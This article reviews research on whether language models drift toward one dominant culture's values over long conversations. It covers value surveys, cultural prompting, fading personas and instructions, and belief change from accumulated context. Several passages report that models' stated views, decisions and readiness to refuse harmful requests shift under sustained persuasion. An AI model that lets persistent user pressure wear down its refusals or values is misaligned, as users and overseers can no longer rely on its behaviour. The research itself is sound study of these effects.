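# Drift of language models toward one dominant culture in long conversations

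## The concern and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from an enormous body of existing text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. People all over the world ask these systems about parents, marriage, work and religion, and the answers reflect values, whether or not anyone intended them to. Researchers have spent several years measuring which values, mostly by asking a model one question at a time. A more recent worry is that a model might begin a conversation in keeping with the user's culture and then drift, message by message, toward the values of one culture that its training text overrepresents.

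Gareth Barkin, an anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than thirty years, described a simple case of the underlying problem in Asia Times. A friend in Indonesia asked ChatGPT, in Bahasa Indonesia, how to handle a difficult family dispute. In flawless Indonesian, it advised him to put his own preferences first, communicate directly and consider cutting off relatives if they did not respect his boundaries. Barkin saw American assumptions about personal autonomy in this advice, whereas Indonesian social life tends to give more weight to consensus and family harmony.

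Barkin then questioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in both languages. One of his test words was *malu*, which dictionaries translate as "shame" but which anthropologists describe as an awareness of one's place among other people. The models gave the social meaning when he asked for a definition, but when a scenario used the word, the advice from all three treated *malu* as a private feeling to manage through self-reflection and confidence-building. According to the University of Puget Sound, Barkin worries that the world will end up with "increasingly one kind of common sense".

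He blames the training text, which is mostly English and mostly from the United States. But he notes that the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen have a Chinese slant and tend to recommend silence or indirect phrasing in a workplace disagreement, while Western models recommend speaking to the person directly in private. The dominant culture may therefore differ from model to model, so a test has to identify it for each one.

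The friend's story involves a single question, but the claim is about long conversations. ChatGPT might have started well by suggesting asking an older relative to mediate, then shifted to advising boundaries and cutting people off by the friend's fifteenth follow-up. A test of only the first reply would miss that shift. There is some reason to distrust short tests. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) steered models toward chosen values over ten-turn conversations and found that effects that looked successful early often faded or reversed a few turns later.

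### The parts of a conversation

A *turn* is one message from the user together with the model's reply. When models exchange messages or answers with each other, the equivalent step is a *round*. Papers differ on what counts as a turn. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counts each utterance as a turn, so its eight-round dialogues contain sixteen turns.

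A language model writes each reply from the text of the conversation so far. Anthropic's *Glossary* defines the *context window* as the amount of text a model can look back on, a sort of working memory. That text often begins with a *system prompt*, an instruction that sets the model's general behaviour before the user's first message. Researchers commonly use the system prompt for *cultural conditioning*, which means giving a model a culture to represent or respect. The language of the conversation and what users reveal about themselves can also condition the model in this way.

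Some of a model's behaviour comes from its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from large amounts of data, and *post-training*, in which developers refine its behaviour with further examples and rewards. A model's *default values* are the ones it expresses after both stages when nobody has specified a culture, person or role.

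### Where the concern came from

This concern combines two lines of research that developed separately. In one, researchers asked models survey questions and compared the answers with those of human populations. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, summarise the result as a pull toward Western, educated and liberal positions, even when the prompt assigns a different persona. They also point out that survey answers show which values a model states in isolation, but not whether those values survive disagreement and repeated discussion.

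The other line of research had little to do with culture and studied whether a chatbot keeps up a character or an instruction. Li and colleagues had two copies of a model talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, and used a probe question at every round to check whether the model under test still obeyed its prompt (for example, whether it still replied in French). LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested more recent models in much longer dialogues, over 100 rounds, with fictional characters such as HAL 9000. The characters faded here too, and the answers grew more and more like those of the same model with no character assigned. In both studies the dialogues fitted comfortably inside the models' context windows, so the instruction was still available to the model. *ContextEcho* (2026)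 reports drift from the usual assistant character across 23 models from ten organisations, though it gave the models transcripts of coding sessions that they had not produced themselves.

The concern comes from combining the two lines of research. If an assigned character fades into the default, and the default is Western, then an assigned Indonesian adviser should fade into a Western one. This inference could fail for two reasons. First, a culture may not behave like a fictional character, particularly when the user keeps reminding the model of it by writing in Indonesian about Indonesian relatives. Second, a conversation can drift toward something other than the default. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model under test gradually adopted the other chatbot's instruction. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes movement away from the default character, most often in conversations about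 philosophy and therapy, while coding conversations stayed stable. A long conversation about a family dispute resembles therapy more than coding, so it may also move away from the default.

### Four outcomes

"The model lost the culture" can mean several things, which an invented example can help separate. Suppose a researcher runs the family dispute as three long conversations with the same model. The system prompt asks for advice suited to an Indonesian family in the first, a Nigerian family in the second and a Brazilian family in the third. A judge scores each reply from 0 (family obligation settles everything) to 10 (personal autonomy settles everything). Suppose also that people average 3 on this scale in Indonesia, 1 in Nigeria, 5 in Brazil and 8 in the United States. The first four rows of the table each illustrate one of the four outcomes, and the last row combines narrowing and directional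 pull.

| Case | Turn 1: Indonesian, Nigerian, Brazilian | Turn 20: Indonesian, Nigerian, Brazilian |
|---|---|---|
| Failed instantiation | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Failed retention only | 3, 1, 5 | 5, 3, 1 |
| Narrowing without directional pull | 3, 1, 5 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Directional pull without narrowing | 3, 1, 5 | 5, 3, 7 |
| Narrowing with directional pull | 3, 1, 5 | 7, 7, 8 |

Atif and colleagues distinguish *instantiation*, whether the model expresses the assigned culture at the start, from *retention*, whether a culture it did express is still there later. In the top row the model gives only American advice, as Barkin's friend found, so it never expresses an assigned culture that it could drift away from. In the row below, every conversation ends up far from where it should be, yet the three are as different from each other as before and on average no closer to the American score. A benchmark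 that checks only whether cultural requirements still hold would correctly record a bad failure here, but it would not have found any sign of a dominant culture. The same is true of what Zheng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CulSTAR*, call cultural drift, which is the weakening, replacement or contradiction of a cultural requirement that still applies.

*Narrowing* is a decrease, over the course of an interaction, in the differences between a model's outputs under different cultural conditions. It can only be seen by comparing conversations. The Indonesian user in the third row gets a perfect 3 throughout, and nothing in that transcript shows that Nigerians and Brazilians now get the same advice. Narrowing can also happen while individual scores stay good. If the replies moved from 3, 1, 5 to 3, 2, 4, no conversation would be off by more than one point, but the range would have halved. Xu,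 Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Beyond Alignment* that when each model in a group represents a culture, every model can stay fairly close to its own country's survey answers while the group is far more uniform than the countries are.

*Directional pull* is movement over turns toward one identifiable culture or set of values. In the fourth row, every conversation moves two points toward the American score, so the gaps between conversations stay the same.

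The full concern is that advice to users in different countries loses its variety by converging on one culture, which requires both narrowing and directional pull. Narrowing can happen alone. For example, a model might grow cautious as a conversation lengthens and tell everybody to see a counsellor, which would reduce variety without favouring any culture. Directional pull can also happen alone, when advice becomes somewhat more American everywhere but still differs between countries. Only the last row shows both together.

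Both effects must also grow as the conversation gets longer. The top row has the most uniform and most American advice in the table, but none of that is due to the conversation. Anyone who tested that model only at turn 20 would see 8, 8, 8 and might easily attribute the result to the previous nineteen turns.

### Yardsticks for values

Real studies need something better than a made-up scale, and several draw on the *World Values Survey* (WVS), which has surveyed people's values and beliefs in waves since the early 1980s. According to Atif and colleagues, its seventh wave has some 290 questions and covers about 90,000 people in 66 countries.

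The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed these answers into a map with two axes. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the axis from *traditional* to *secular-rational* values as a measure of how important religious doctrine is in a society. It describes the axis from *survival* to *self-expression* values as an indicator of how free people are from kinship obligations when they plan their lives. Advice to cut off one's relatives would register on the second axis. The English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe both lie toward the self-expression end, so a model that moves that way could be approaching either. To claim that a model is pulled toward American values, a researcher has to show that its answers come closer to American ones than to those of the other candidate cultures.

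Other studies use the scheme of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which starts from individuals. Schwartz (2022) arranges ten basic values in a circle, with each value opposite the ones it conflicts with most. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and concern for others' welfare (self-transcendence) is opposite the pursuit of one's own interests and status (self-enhancement). Liscio and colleagues take one pair of values from each opposition: self-direction and security, and universalism and power. Schwartz points out that people can pursue both values in a pair, but not in a single act, so the pairs are useful for testing which value a piece of advice favours. The pairs do not represent differences between countries, because Schwartz expects people everywhere to feel these conflicts, and most societies rank the ten values in a broadly similar order on average. If a model moves from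 security toward self-direction, the direction of the change is clear, but finding out whose values it now resembles requires a further comparison with human populations.

Country figures are a crude measure of culture. Xu and colleagues treat each country's most common answer to a question as its position, so a question that splits a population 52 to 48 counts the same as one on which nearly everyone agrees. Atif and colleagues partly avoid this problem by placing individual respondents on the map's two axes, where two people from the same country can be far apart. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) breaks national answers down by subgroup, with personas such as "Chinese, Buddhist". Neither approach solves the deeper problem that surveys record what people tell an interviewer, which may differ from what they would want from an adviser during a family quarrel.

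The form of the question also affects the result. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, asked GPT-4o to respond as someone from a given country would, on 72 questions with two options each. Its similarity to Chinese respondents was 0.60 when it could only name an option and 0.68 when it reasoned first. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, but the scores for the United States, Japan and India rose too. When the task was to write a blog post or speak at a public debate, 40% of the answers for China contained no stance that the researchers could classify. If a study of long conversations compares a multiple-choice answer at turn 1 with free advice at turn 20, some of the difference will come from the change of format, and there will be no way to tell how much.

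## What single-question tests show

Most evidence about models' default values comes from single questions, each asked in a new conversation. These tests establish the starting point for any drift by measuring which values a model expresses when nobody has named a culture, and how much its answers change when somebody does.

### Naming a country

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They asked each model the ten survey questions that place countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map, telling it to answer as "an average human being" or, in other wordings, as a "typical person" or "world citizen". They then used the answers to place each model on the map and compare it with 107 countries and territories.

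All five models were closest to the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. For GPT-4o, the closest country was Finland (distance 0.20) and the furthest was Jordan (4.10). The models' answers were similar on self-expression but differed on religion and authority. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the world average on the traditional versus secular-rational axis, while GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular.

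Tao and colleagues then told each model that it was a person born and living in a particular country. This technique, *cultural prompting*, cut the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and the survey results from 2.42 to 1.57. With the three newest models, it reduced the distance for 71–81% of countries. Jordan's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43 and Taiwan's from 2.40 to 3.94.

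GPT-4o's default answers were closer to those of real Finns than the answers it gave when told to be a Finn. If that instruction gradually lost its effect in a long conversation, the answers would return to the default, and measured accuracy would rise even as the model lost its assigned culture. With a Jordanian persona, the same lapse would make measured accuracy fall sharply.

Later work added more models and languages. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) put 63 questions to ten models from American, European and Chinese companies, in 11 languages. Thirty-nine questions came from the WVS and 24 from the Values Survey Module (VSM), a questionnaire based on Geert Hofstede's research into national cultures. Each question came in four forms: with no perspective specified, with a request to answer as a human, and with a request to answer as, say, a Turkish person,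 either in Turkish or in English. Twelve repetitions of each combination produced 332,640 answers.

Naming a nationality brought the models' answers closer to those of that country's respondents than switching to its language did, and doing both worked no better than naming the nationality in English. With either method, the answers still leaned toward the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, four of the 11 countries. The ten models gave much the same answers, fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on a few, such as social tolerance. This neutrality may explain part of the lean, since a model that mostly picks middle options will resemble any country whose averages lie near the middle.

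### Changing the language

Users rarely state their nationality, so the language they write in may be the only cue a model gets. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked whether models that are better at a language also represent its speakers better. They tested nine models from Google's Gemma family, AI2's OLMo family and OpenAI's GPT turbo series in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They had each model imagine ten random people and write what each would say about a topic, rather than give its own opinion. A language model then labelled each statement as for or against, and they correlated the share in favour on each topic with the share among real survey respondents.

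Better language skills did not reliably come with closer cultural alignment. For Gemma, the two rose together in all four languages, but for OLMo they did so only in Danish and Dutch. The OpenAI models showed no clear relationship in Danish and Dutch and a negative one in English and Portuguese.

Rystrøm and colleagues also counted a model as US-centric in a language if its answers matched those of Americans better than those of people in the countries where that language is native. All nine models were US-centric in English and Portuguese, but only one was US-centric in Danish and none were in Dutch. One possible explanation is that Danish and Dutch texts each come mostly from a single country and so reflect more uniform values.

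The results for individual languages do not seem reliable enough to support strong conclusions. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested six models, Rystrøm and colleagues found almost the opposite: five of the six were US-centric in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Between the two versions, they added the OLMo family and replaced the model judge, among other changes. The finding for English is the same in both versions.

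### Placing a default between two cultures

A model's distance from one country does not show whether it is closer to that country than to another. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, addressed this by projecting answers onto a line between two cultures. The system they tested, JEV, is unusual in that it returns a probability for each answer option and never writes text. They gave it the 24 VSM questions in English and Arabic, as 12 Saudi personas, as 12 American personas matched in age and gender, and with no persona.

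The VSM condenses a set of answers into six scores, for traits such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power, so each set is a point in a six-dimensional space. Let $u$ be the average of the American personas, $s$ the average of the Saudi personas and $b$ the default. The default's position is

$$t = \frac{(b-u)\cdot(s-u)}{\lVert s-u\rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means the default is level with the American personas, and 1 means it is level with the Saudi ones. JEV's default was 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic.

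The default was also far from the line between the American and Saudi personas, so it was less American than these figures suggest. If that line were 100 metres long, JEV's default in English would be level with the 8-metre mark but 61 metres to the side. It would be about 61 metres from the American personas and 111 metres from the Saudi personas, which is nearer to the American end but not close to either.

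The two endpoints are also JEV's own portrayals of Americans and Saudis, and real people may score differently. Asseri and Asseri compared the gap between the two sets of personas with the gap between Hofstede's published scores for the two countries. The personas covered 87% of the published gap in the right direction in English and 62% in Arabic. In both languages, however, the errors amounted to about 60% of that gap. For example, JEV's Saudi personas were less oriented to the long term than its American ones, while Hofstede's scores rank Saudi Arabia above the United States on this measure.

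The default was fairly robust to the form of the request. It was closer to the American personas in 15 of the 16 combinations of eight ways of asking and two languages. The exception was a request in Arabic to predict how an undescribed respondent would answer, where the default was at 0.53, about halfway between the two sets of personas.

### From questionnaires to advice

Barkin's friend wanted help with his family, and *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested requests closer to his than survey questions are. Jeripity Venkata gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" The dilemmas covered matters such as arranged marriage, duties to parents and disagreement with a manager. Some prompts named the user's country ("I am from India"), some used the country's language and some did both.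 Two model judges rated the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted the user's country's score on a related WVS question, converted to the same scale.

On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap reached 1.85 points for Nigeria. The topics with the widest gaps were women's careers after marriage and arranged marriage, at about 1.8 points each. On challenging a manager, the models recommended slightly more deference than the survey answers implied.

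I would not take the 0.76 literally, because it compares a judge's rating of advice with a converted survey average, and a gap of zero between the two need not mean a perfect match. The benchmark for arranged marriage, for instance, is a question about divorce. Germany's gap was 0.68, not far below India's 0.82, so either the models are also considerably more individualist than Germans or the two scales don't line up. Comparisons between countries are safer, because a constant error would cancel out, and Nigeria's gap is still more than a point wider than Germany's.

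Japan was the only country with a negative gap (−0.43 points). Jeripity Venkata attributes this to outdated stereotypes of the Japanese as group-minded. That may be right, but Japan also had the most individualist survey score of the ten countries, so a model that gave everyone much the same advice could also produce a negative gap there.

The effect of the prompt's language varied by model. When the country was already stated, switching to the local language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, by about 0.14 points each. GPT-5.4 showed no clear change. A conversation in Indonesian may therefore move one model's advice toward the user's culture and another's away from it.

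### Which culture is the default?

The default also depends on the subject. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." for the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil, and with no culture named. They collected 600 English metaphors about five concepts and used a second model to measure how much they differed in meaning.

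The default metaphors for time and death were closer to the American ones than to the Indian or Brazilian ones, and those for death were also closer to the American ones than to the Chinese ones. For family, there was no significant difference for any country. Default metaphors for success were closer to Japan's than to America's, and those for freedom were closer to Brazil's than to America's but closer to America's than to India's. These three results only just passed the usual threshold for significance, and among 20 comparisons about one would do so by chance. The results for time and death are better supported, but they come from a single model, and for neither concept was the default significantly closer to the United States than to Japan.

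Researchers usually call the default culture "Western", but that label probably covers more than one culture. Rystrøm and colleagues note that about 8% of Danes oppose abortion, against nearly 40% of Americans, so a model cannot match both. GPT-4o's nearest neighbour on the values map was Finland, and the four countries that Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's models favoured included the Netherlands and Germany. Yet in English, Rystrøm and colleagues' models matched Americans better than people in other English-speaking countries, including Britain. A conversation could therefore drift toward at least two "Western" cultures, one American and one northern European, which differ on some of the subjects people most want advice about.

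In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025), the country where a model was made was a poor guide to its default culture. Luther and Brown gave the VSM to two DeepSeek models and four OpenAI models in English and Chinese. They told the models to answer as an American, told them to answer as a Chinese person, or specified no nationality. Both DeepSeek models came out closer to the United States than to China under all six combinations of language and instruction. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matched China well when the questions were in Chinese and no nationality was specified, and GPT-4 was closer to China even in English.

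This comparison is problematic because each VSM score includes a constant that the researcher chooses, and Hofstede's country scores were published without theirs. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn point out that absolute scores therefore cannot be compared. Luther and Brown chose constants that put their results between 0 and 100, and a different choice could have changed which country was nearer. Asseri and Asseri avoided the problem by comparing JEV's scores only with each other, so that the constants cancelled.

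Still, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found the same pattern in Chinese models as in the others, both on the VSM and on WVS questions that have no such constants. Barkin, by contrast, noticed a Chinese slant in DeepSeek's and Qwen's advice. The two findings may be compatible, since a model could give Dutch-sounding answers to a survey and Chinese-sounding advice about a colleague. None of these studies tested the same Chinese model on both survey questions and requests for advice.

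### Good matches with too little difference

Xu and colleagues point out that close matches can hide too much uniformity in groups of models, and the same is true of a single model. Suppose people in three countries typically choose options 1, 2 and 3 respectively on a four-option question, and a model loses a third of the credit for each step between its answer and the typical one.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Alignment | Diversity |
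|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 100 | 44 |
| Model with one answer for everyone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 78 | 0 |
| Model one step too high everywhere | 2 | 3 | 4 | 67 | 44 |

*Alignment* is the average credit a model gets for matching people's answers. *Diversity* is the average credit lost when one country's answer is compared with another's. The model that ignores culture altogether gets a better alignment score than the model that preserves every difference between the countries.

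In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) applied these two scores to six small open models, giving them personas from 14 countries and asking them 31 WVS questions. Human respondents had a diversity score of 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2, and those with higher alignment tended to have lower diversity. The researchers then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on real survey answers from those countries. Alignment rose in every model, by up to 12 points, and diversity fell below 11. In Gemma-2, alignment rose by about two points while diversity fell from 17.5 to 0.5.

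The uniform answers were not especially American, and diversity collapsed just as badly when the researchers left American and Australian respondents out of the training data. On a question about trusting people of another nationality, 54% of people chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" for every persona. Models can therefore lack variety between cultures before a conversation begins.

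Some of the variety behind the human score of 37.9 is not cultural, because the score compares individuals from different countries, and two people from the same country would often disagree too. But Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) also found a shortage of variety in models using a different method. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, they surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between adapting accurately to a culture and producing diverse output.

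### One point in a conversation

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn put each question in a separate conversation so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. Jeripity Venkata likewise sent every dilemma to a model with no conversation history. This is a sensible way to measure a default, but a study of drift needs to observe how earlier answers affect later ones. Asseri and Asseri sent JEV all 24 questions in a single request, and the results barely changed, but JEV answers each question in a request independently, so this was not a conversation either.

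Single-question tests don't show whether GPT-4o's close match to Jordan would last for three turns of argument or twenty, but they do allow a testable prediction. If a long conversation returns GPT-4o to its default, a Jordanian persona should move about four units across the values map and end up near Finland. If it moves instead toward the United States, or toward the position the user has been arguing for, something other than the default is causing the drift.

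## How a growing conversation changes a model's views and character

Several factors could change GPT-4o's Jordanian persona as a conversation grows, and researchers have mostly studied them one at a time. Their experiments tracked formatting instructions, fictional characters, moral opinions and a model's default character, but none measured culture, so any conclusion about cultural values is an extrapolation.

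### Instructions that fade

A model would return to its default if the instruction that moved it away stopped influencing it. Li and colleagues suggested a mechanism for this in 2024. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and before each new token it gives every earlier token a weight, called *attention*. In the component of LLaMA2-7B that they plotted, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next turn. The drop coincided with the loss of the instruction, but that doesn't prove it caused the loss. When Li and colleagues artificially raised the attention on the system prompt, the trade-off between following instructions and general performance was better than with two alternative remedies, which fits the explanation.

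Models from 2025 and 2026 still follow instructions less reliably as a conversation grows. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models an instruction in the first message, such as a word limit, and then asked 50 everyday questions. The share of replies that followed the instruction fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last, although the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost no more than 12%. In another version, the user replaced the instruction every ten turns, and compliance returned to its original level each time, even at turn 41. The age of the instruction evidently mattered more than the length of the conversation. Length probably had some effect too, because compliance often fell faster after each replacement than it had at the start.

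*DIAL* (2026) reports a similar pattern for concepts that a model has to work into its replies. With two methods that stated the concept only in the first message, concept scores fell to 0.14 and 0.20 by the tenth turn, close to the 0.16 scored by a model that never received the concept. When the prompt restated the concept at every turn, the score at the tenth turn was 1.27. A low score indicates that the concept is missing from the replies, but it provides little evidence of what the model drifted toward.

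Luz de Araujo and colleagues have better evidence on that, because they measured the return to the default with a personality questionnaire, which can detect movement in any direction. They gave it to the models at ten points in each dialogue. The models' readiness to refuse harmful requests also moved toward the default. The assigned personality faded more when the user asked for recipes and travel plans than when the user interviewed the character about itself. An assigned culture might likewise last longer in a conversation about family customs than in one about spreadsheets.

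An accident showed how much can depend on whether the model receives the instruction at all. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated a personal agent named Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and one day answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. The software had been sending Paul's description to the model only when a session began, and on every later turn it sent the conversation history without it.

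Fraile Navarro recreated both arrangements. When the description was present at every turn, the agent never slipped out of the Paul persona in 20 sessions, even after 15 automated status checks. When the description was present only at the start, the persona failed in some way in 37 of 40 sessions. A single status check was enough to cause failure, and further checks did not make it more likely. But when the conversation included many references to Paul before the description disappeared, the agent kept speaking as Paul in all 20 sessions.

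The change could also be hard to notice. In ten sessions where the user did not mention Paul by name, the agent chatted normally without its description, but it identified itself as Claude every time Fraile Navarro asked who was speaking. A model with an assigned culture could similarly keep using Indonesian greetings and forms of address after its advice had reverted. A researcher would need to check that the model was still receiving the cultural instruction before attributing such a change to the length of the conversation.

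### Views that follow the conversation

A model's opinions can change even if nobody has assigned it a character. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them a task and then asked the same question again. In one experiment, the task was a ten-round debate with a model from a different family about a moral dilemma or a potentially unsafe request. One dilemma was whether a city should let artists stage a loud street performance before all their permits had arrived. The researchers chose cases on which the two models disagreed. Each model had to pick a statement for or against, both before and after the debate.

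In a second experiment, models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures. Questions before and after the reading covered 51 policies, such as gun control and a universal basic income.

The researchers also tested behaviour by having the model make a decision instead of stating a view. For example, it might act as a border officer dealing with a traveller who lacks documents. Another model then judged which side the decision favoured. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

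| Model | Debate: stated view | Debate: behaviour | Reading: stated view | Reading: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |

Models change some answers when asked the same questions twice. Geng and colleagues do not report a condition in which a model answered again with nothing in between, so part of each figure may be this inconsistency. That part is probably small for GPT-5 on policy questions, because only 1.7% of its stated views changed after a third task, researching a text on the web. Answers to the dilemmas may be less stable, since the researchers deliberately picked contested ones. Even so, two random choices between two options would differ only half the time, and GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its answers when the other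 model was instructed to persuade it with facts. Inconsistency cannot easily explain that figure, but it could explain a good part of Claude's 24.9%.

After the models read a text, their stated views moved toward its politics. The shift was larger for conservative texts, probably because the models started out progressive and had more room to move that way. By the same reasoning, a model with a liberal Western default has more room to move toward a conservative user than toward a liberal one. The text did not have to discuss the policy directly. When the researchers masked the sentences closest in meaning to a question, the shift did not consistently shrink. A long conversation about family duty might therefore change a model's advice on matters the user never raised.

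When the researchers varied the persuasion from two to ten rounds, GPT-5 and Claude changed their stated views early, while their behaviour kept changing as the exchange went on. Advice on a family dispute is arguably closer to behaviour than to a stated view. If so, a study that inserts survey questions into a conversation could find that the model's values had settled while its advice was still changing.

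### Drift away from the default character

Some conversations change a model's character without anybody trying to persuade it. The evidence comes from *activations*, the long lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. For *The Assistant Axis*, researchers asked three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in each role. They averaged the activations for each role, and then did the same for the model's default character. Let $d$ be the average for the default character and $r$ the average across the roles. The axis is the direction from one to the other, $v = d - r$, and a reply with average activations $h$ has the position

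$$p = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

A higher value means the reply is closer to the default character. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with $d = (4, 1)$ and $r = (0, 1)$. A reply at $(3, 5)$ would have position 3 and a later one at $(1, 5)$ would have position 1, so the model would have moved away from its default. The second number does not affect the position. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and a change of cultural values could lie mostly in directions that do not affect the position on this axis.

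The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with no system prompt for the model under test. Replies stayed in the default range in conversations about coding and writing but moved far from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users.

This is evidence against the assumption that a longer conversation always returns a model to its default. The most recent user message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. A model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. If so, a model that drifted while a user described a painful quarrel could return to its default when the user asked for a checklist. In a real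 conversation, however, each message also depends on what came before.

Moving away from the default character does not lead a model to any particular other character. When the researchers artificially pushed Qwen 3 32B away from its default and told it to be an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. If American values are part of the default character, a long and emotional conversation might weaken them, but the experiment does not show which values would replace them.

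*ContextEcho* complicates the finding that coding keeps models stable. Models received part of a real coding session of 1,242 turns, followed by unrelated questions, such as what their favourite programming language was. In a new conversation, models usually reply that they have no preferences. After the session, 17 of the 23 models answered less like a standard assistant than they did after meaningless filler of the same length, so length alone did not cause the difference. For each of the 17, the difference was at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

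In a larger test with 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and declined slightly afterwards. Its size is uncertain, because scores from five model judges differed even in whether the average shift was positive or negative. Still, researchers who compared only the first and last turns of such a session could mistake an early jump for gradual drift.

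### Drift that levels off

Even a gradual slide need not continue for as long as the conversation does. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that a model may settle at a stable distance from the behaviour its instructions call for, which they call a *context equilibrium*. To measure that distance, they compared the probabilities that a model assigned to possible next tokens with those that GPT-4.1 assigned. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and rises as they move apart. They describe the change in this divergence, $D$, from turn $t$ to the next as

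$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

Here $g_t(D_t)$ is the systematic change, which depends on how far the model has already drifted. The term $\eta_t$ is random variation, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of any correction, such as a reminder of the original goal.

In an invented example without random variation, the systematic change in divergence $D$ at each turn is $2 - 0.5D$. A model that starts with no divergence goes to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75. Each step is half the size of the one before, and the divergence approaches 4, where the systematic change is zero. If the user gives a reminder worth 1 point when the divergence is 4, it falls to 3, then climbs to 3.5 and 3.75. Only repeated reminders lower the equilibrium, which would be 2 if the user gave the same reminder at every turn.

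Dongre and colleagues tested this idea in two settings. In the first, models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user pressed for a more casual style. In the second, the models played customers with a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. In both, the divergence fluctuated around a stable level instead of climbing steadily.

To estimate that level, the researchers fitted a straight line, $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$, which gives an equilibrium of $-a/b$. For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, $a$ was 15.5 and $b$ was −1.05, so the equilibrium was 14.8. They interpret the negative slope as a force that pulls the model back whenever it drifts too far. But these values imply that

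$$D_{t+1} = 15.5 - 0.05D_t$$

so the divergence at one turn has almost no bearing on the next. Random numbers scattered around 14.8 would produce much the same slope with no force at all. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, the slope was −2.44, which, taken literally, describes swings that grow at every turn. The results do suggest that divergence failed to build up over these short conversations, but they are weak evidence that anything was pulling it back. Part of the 14.8 may also be a permanent difference between Llama and GPT-4.1 rather than drift.

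Reminders had a modest effect. In the customer conversations, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by 6–12% and raised a model judge's ratings of the replies by 16–27%. However, the fitted equilibrium for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders.

In other conversations, the drift shows no sign of levelling off. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two other models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Over 14 replies, model judges' ratings of the student's symptoms fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a scale from 0 to 54, and were still falling at the end. Short reminders to stay in character slowed the later part of the decline by 22–27%, and repeating the full character description slowed it by 35–38%. These effects wore off quickly. When the researchers gave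 three reminders or repetitions on a fixed schedule, scores held roughly steady in the stretches that included one and fell by about five points in the others.

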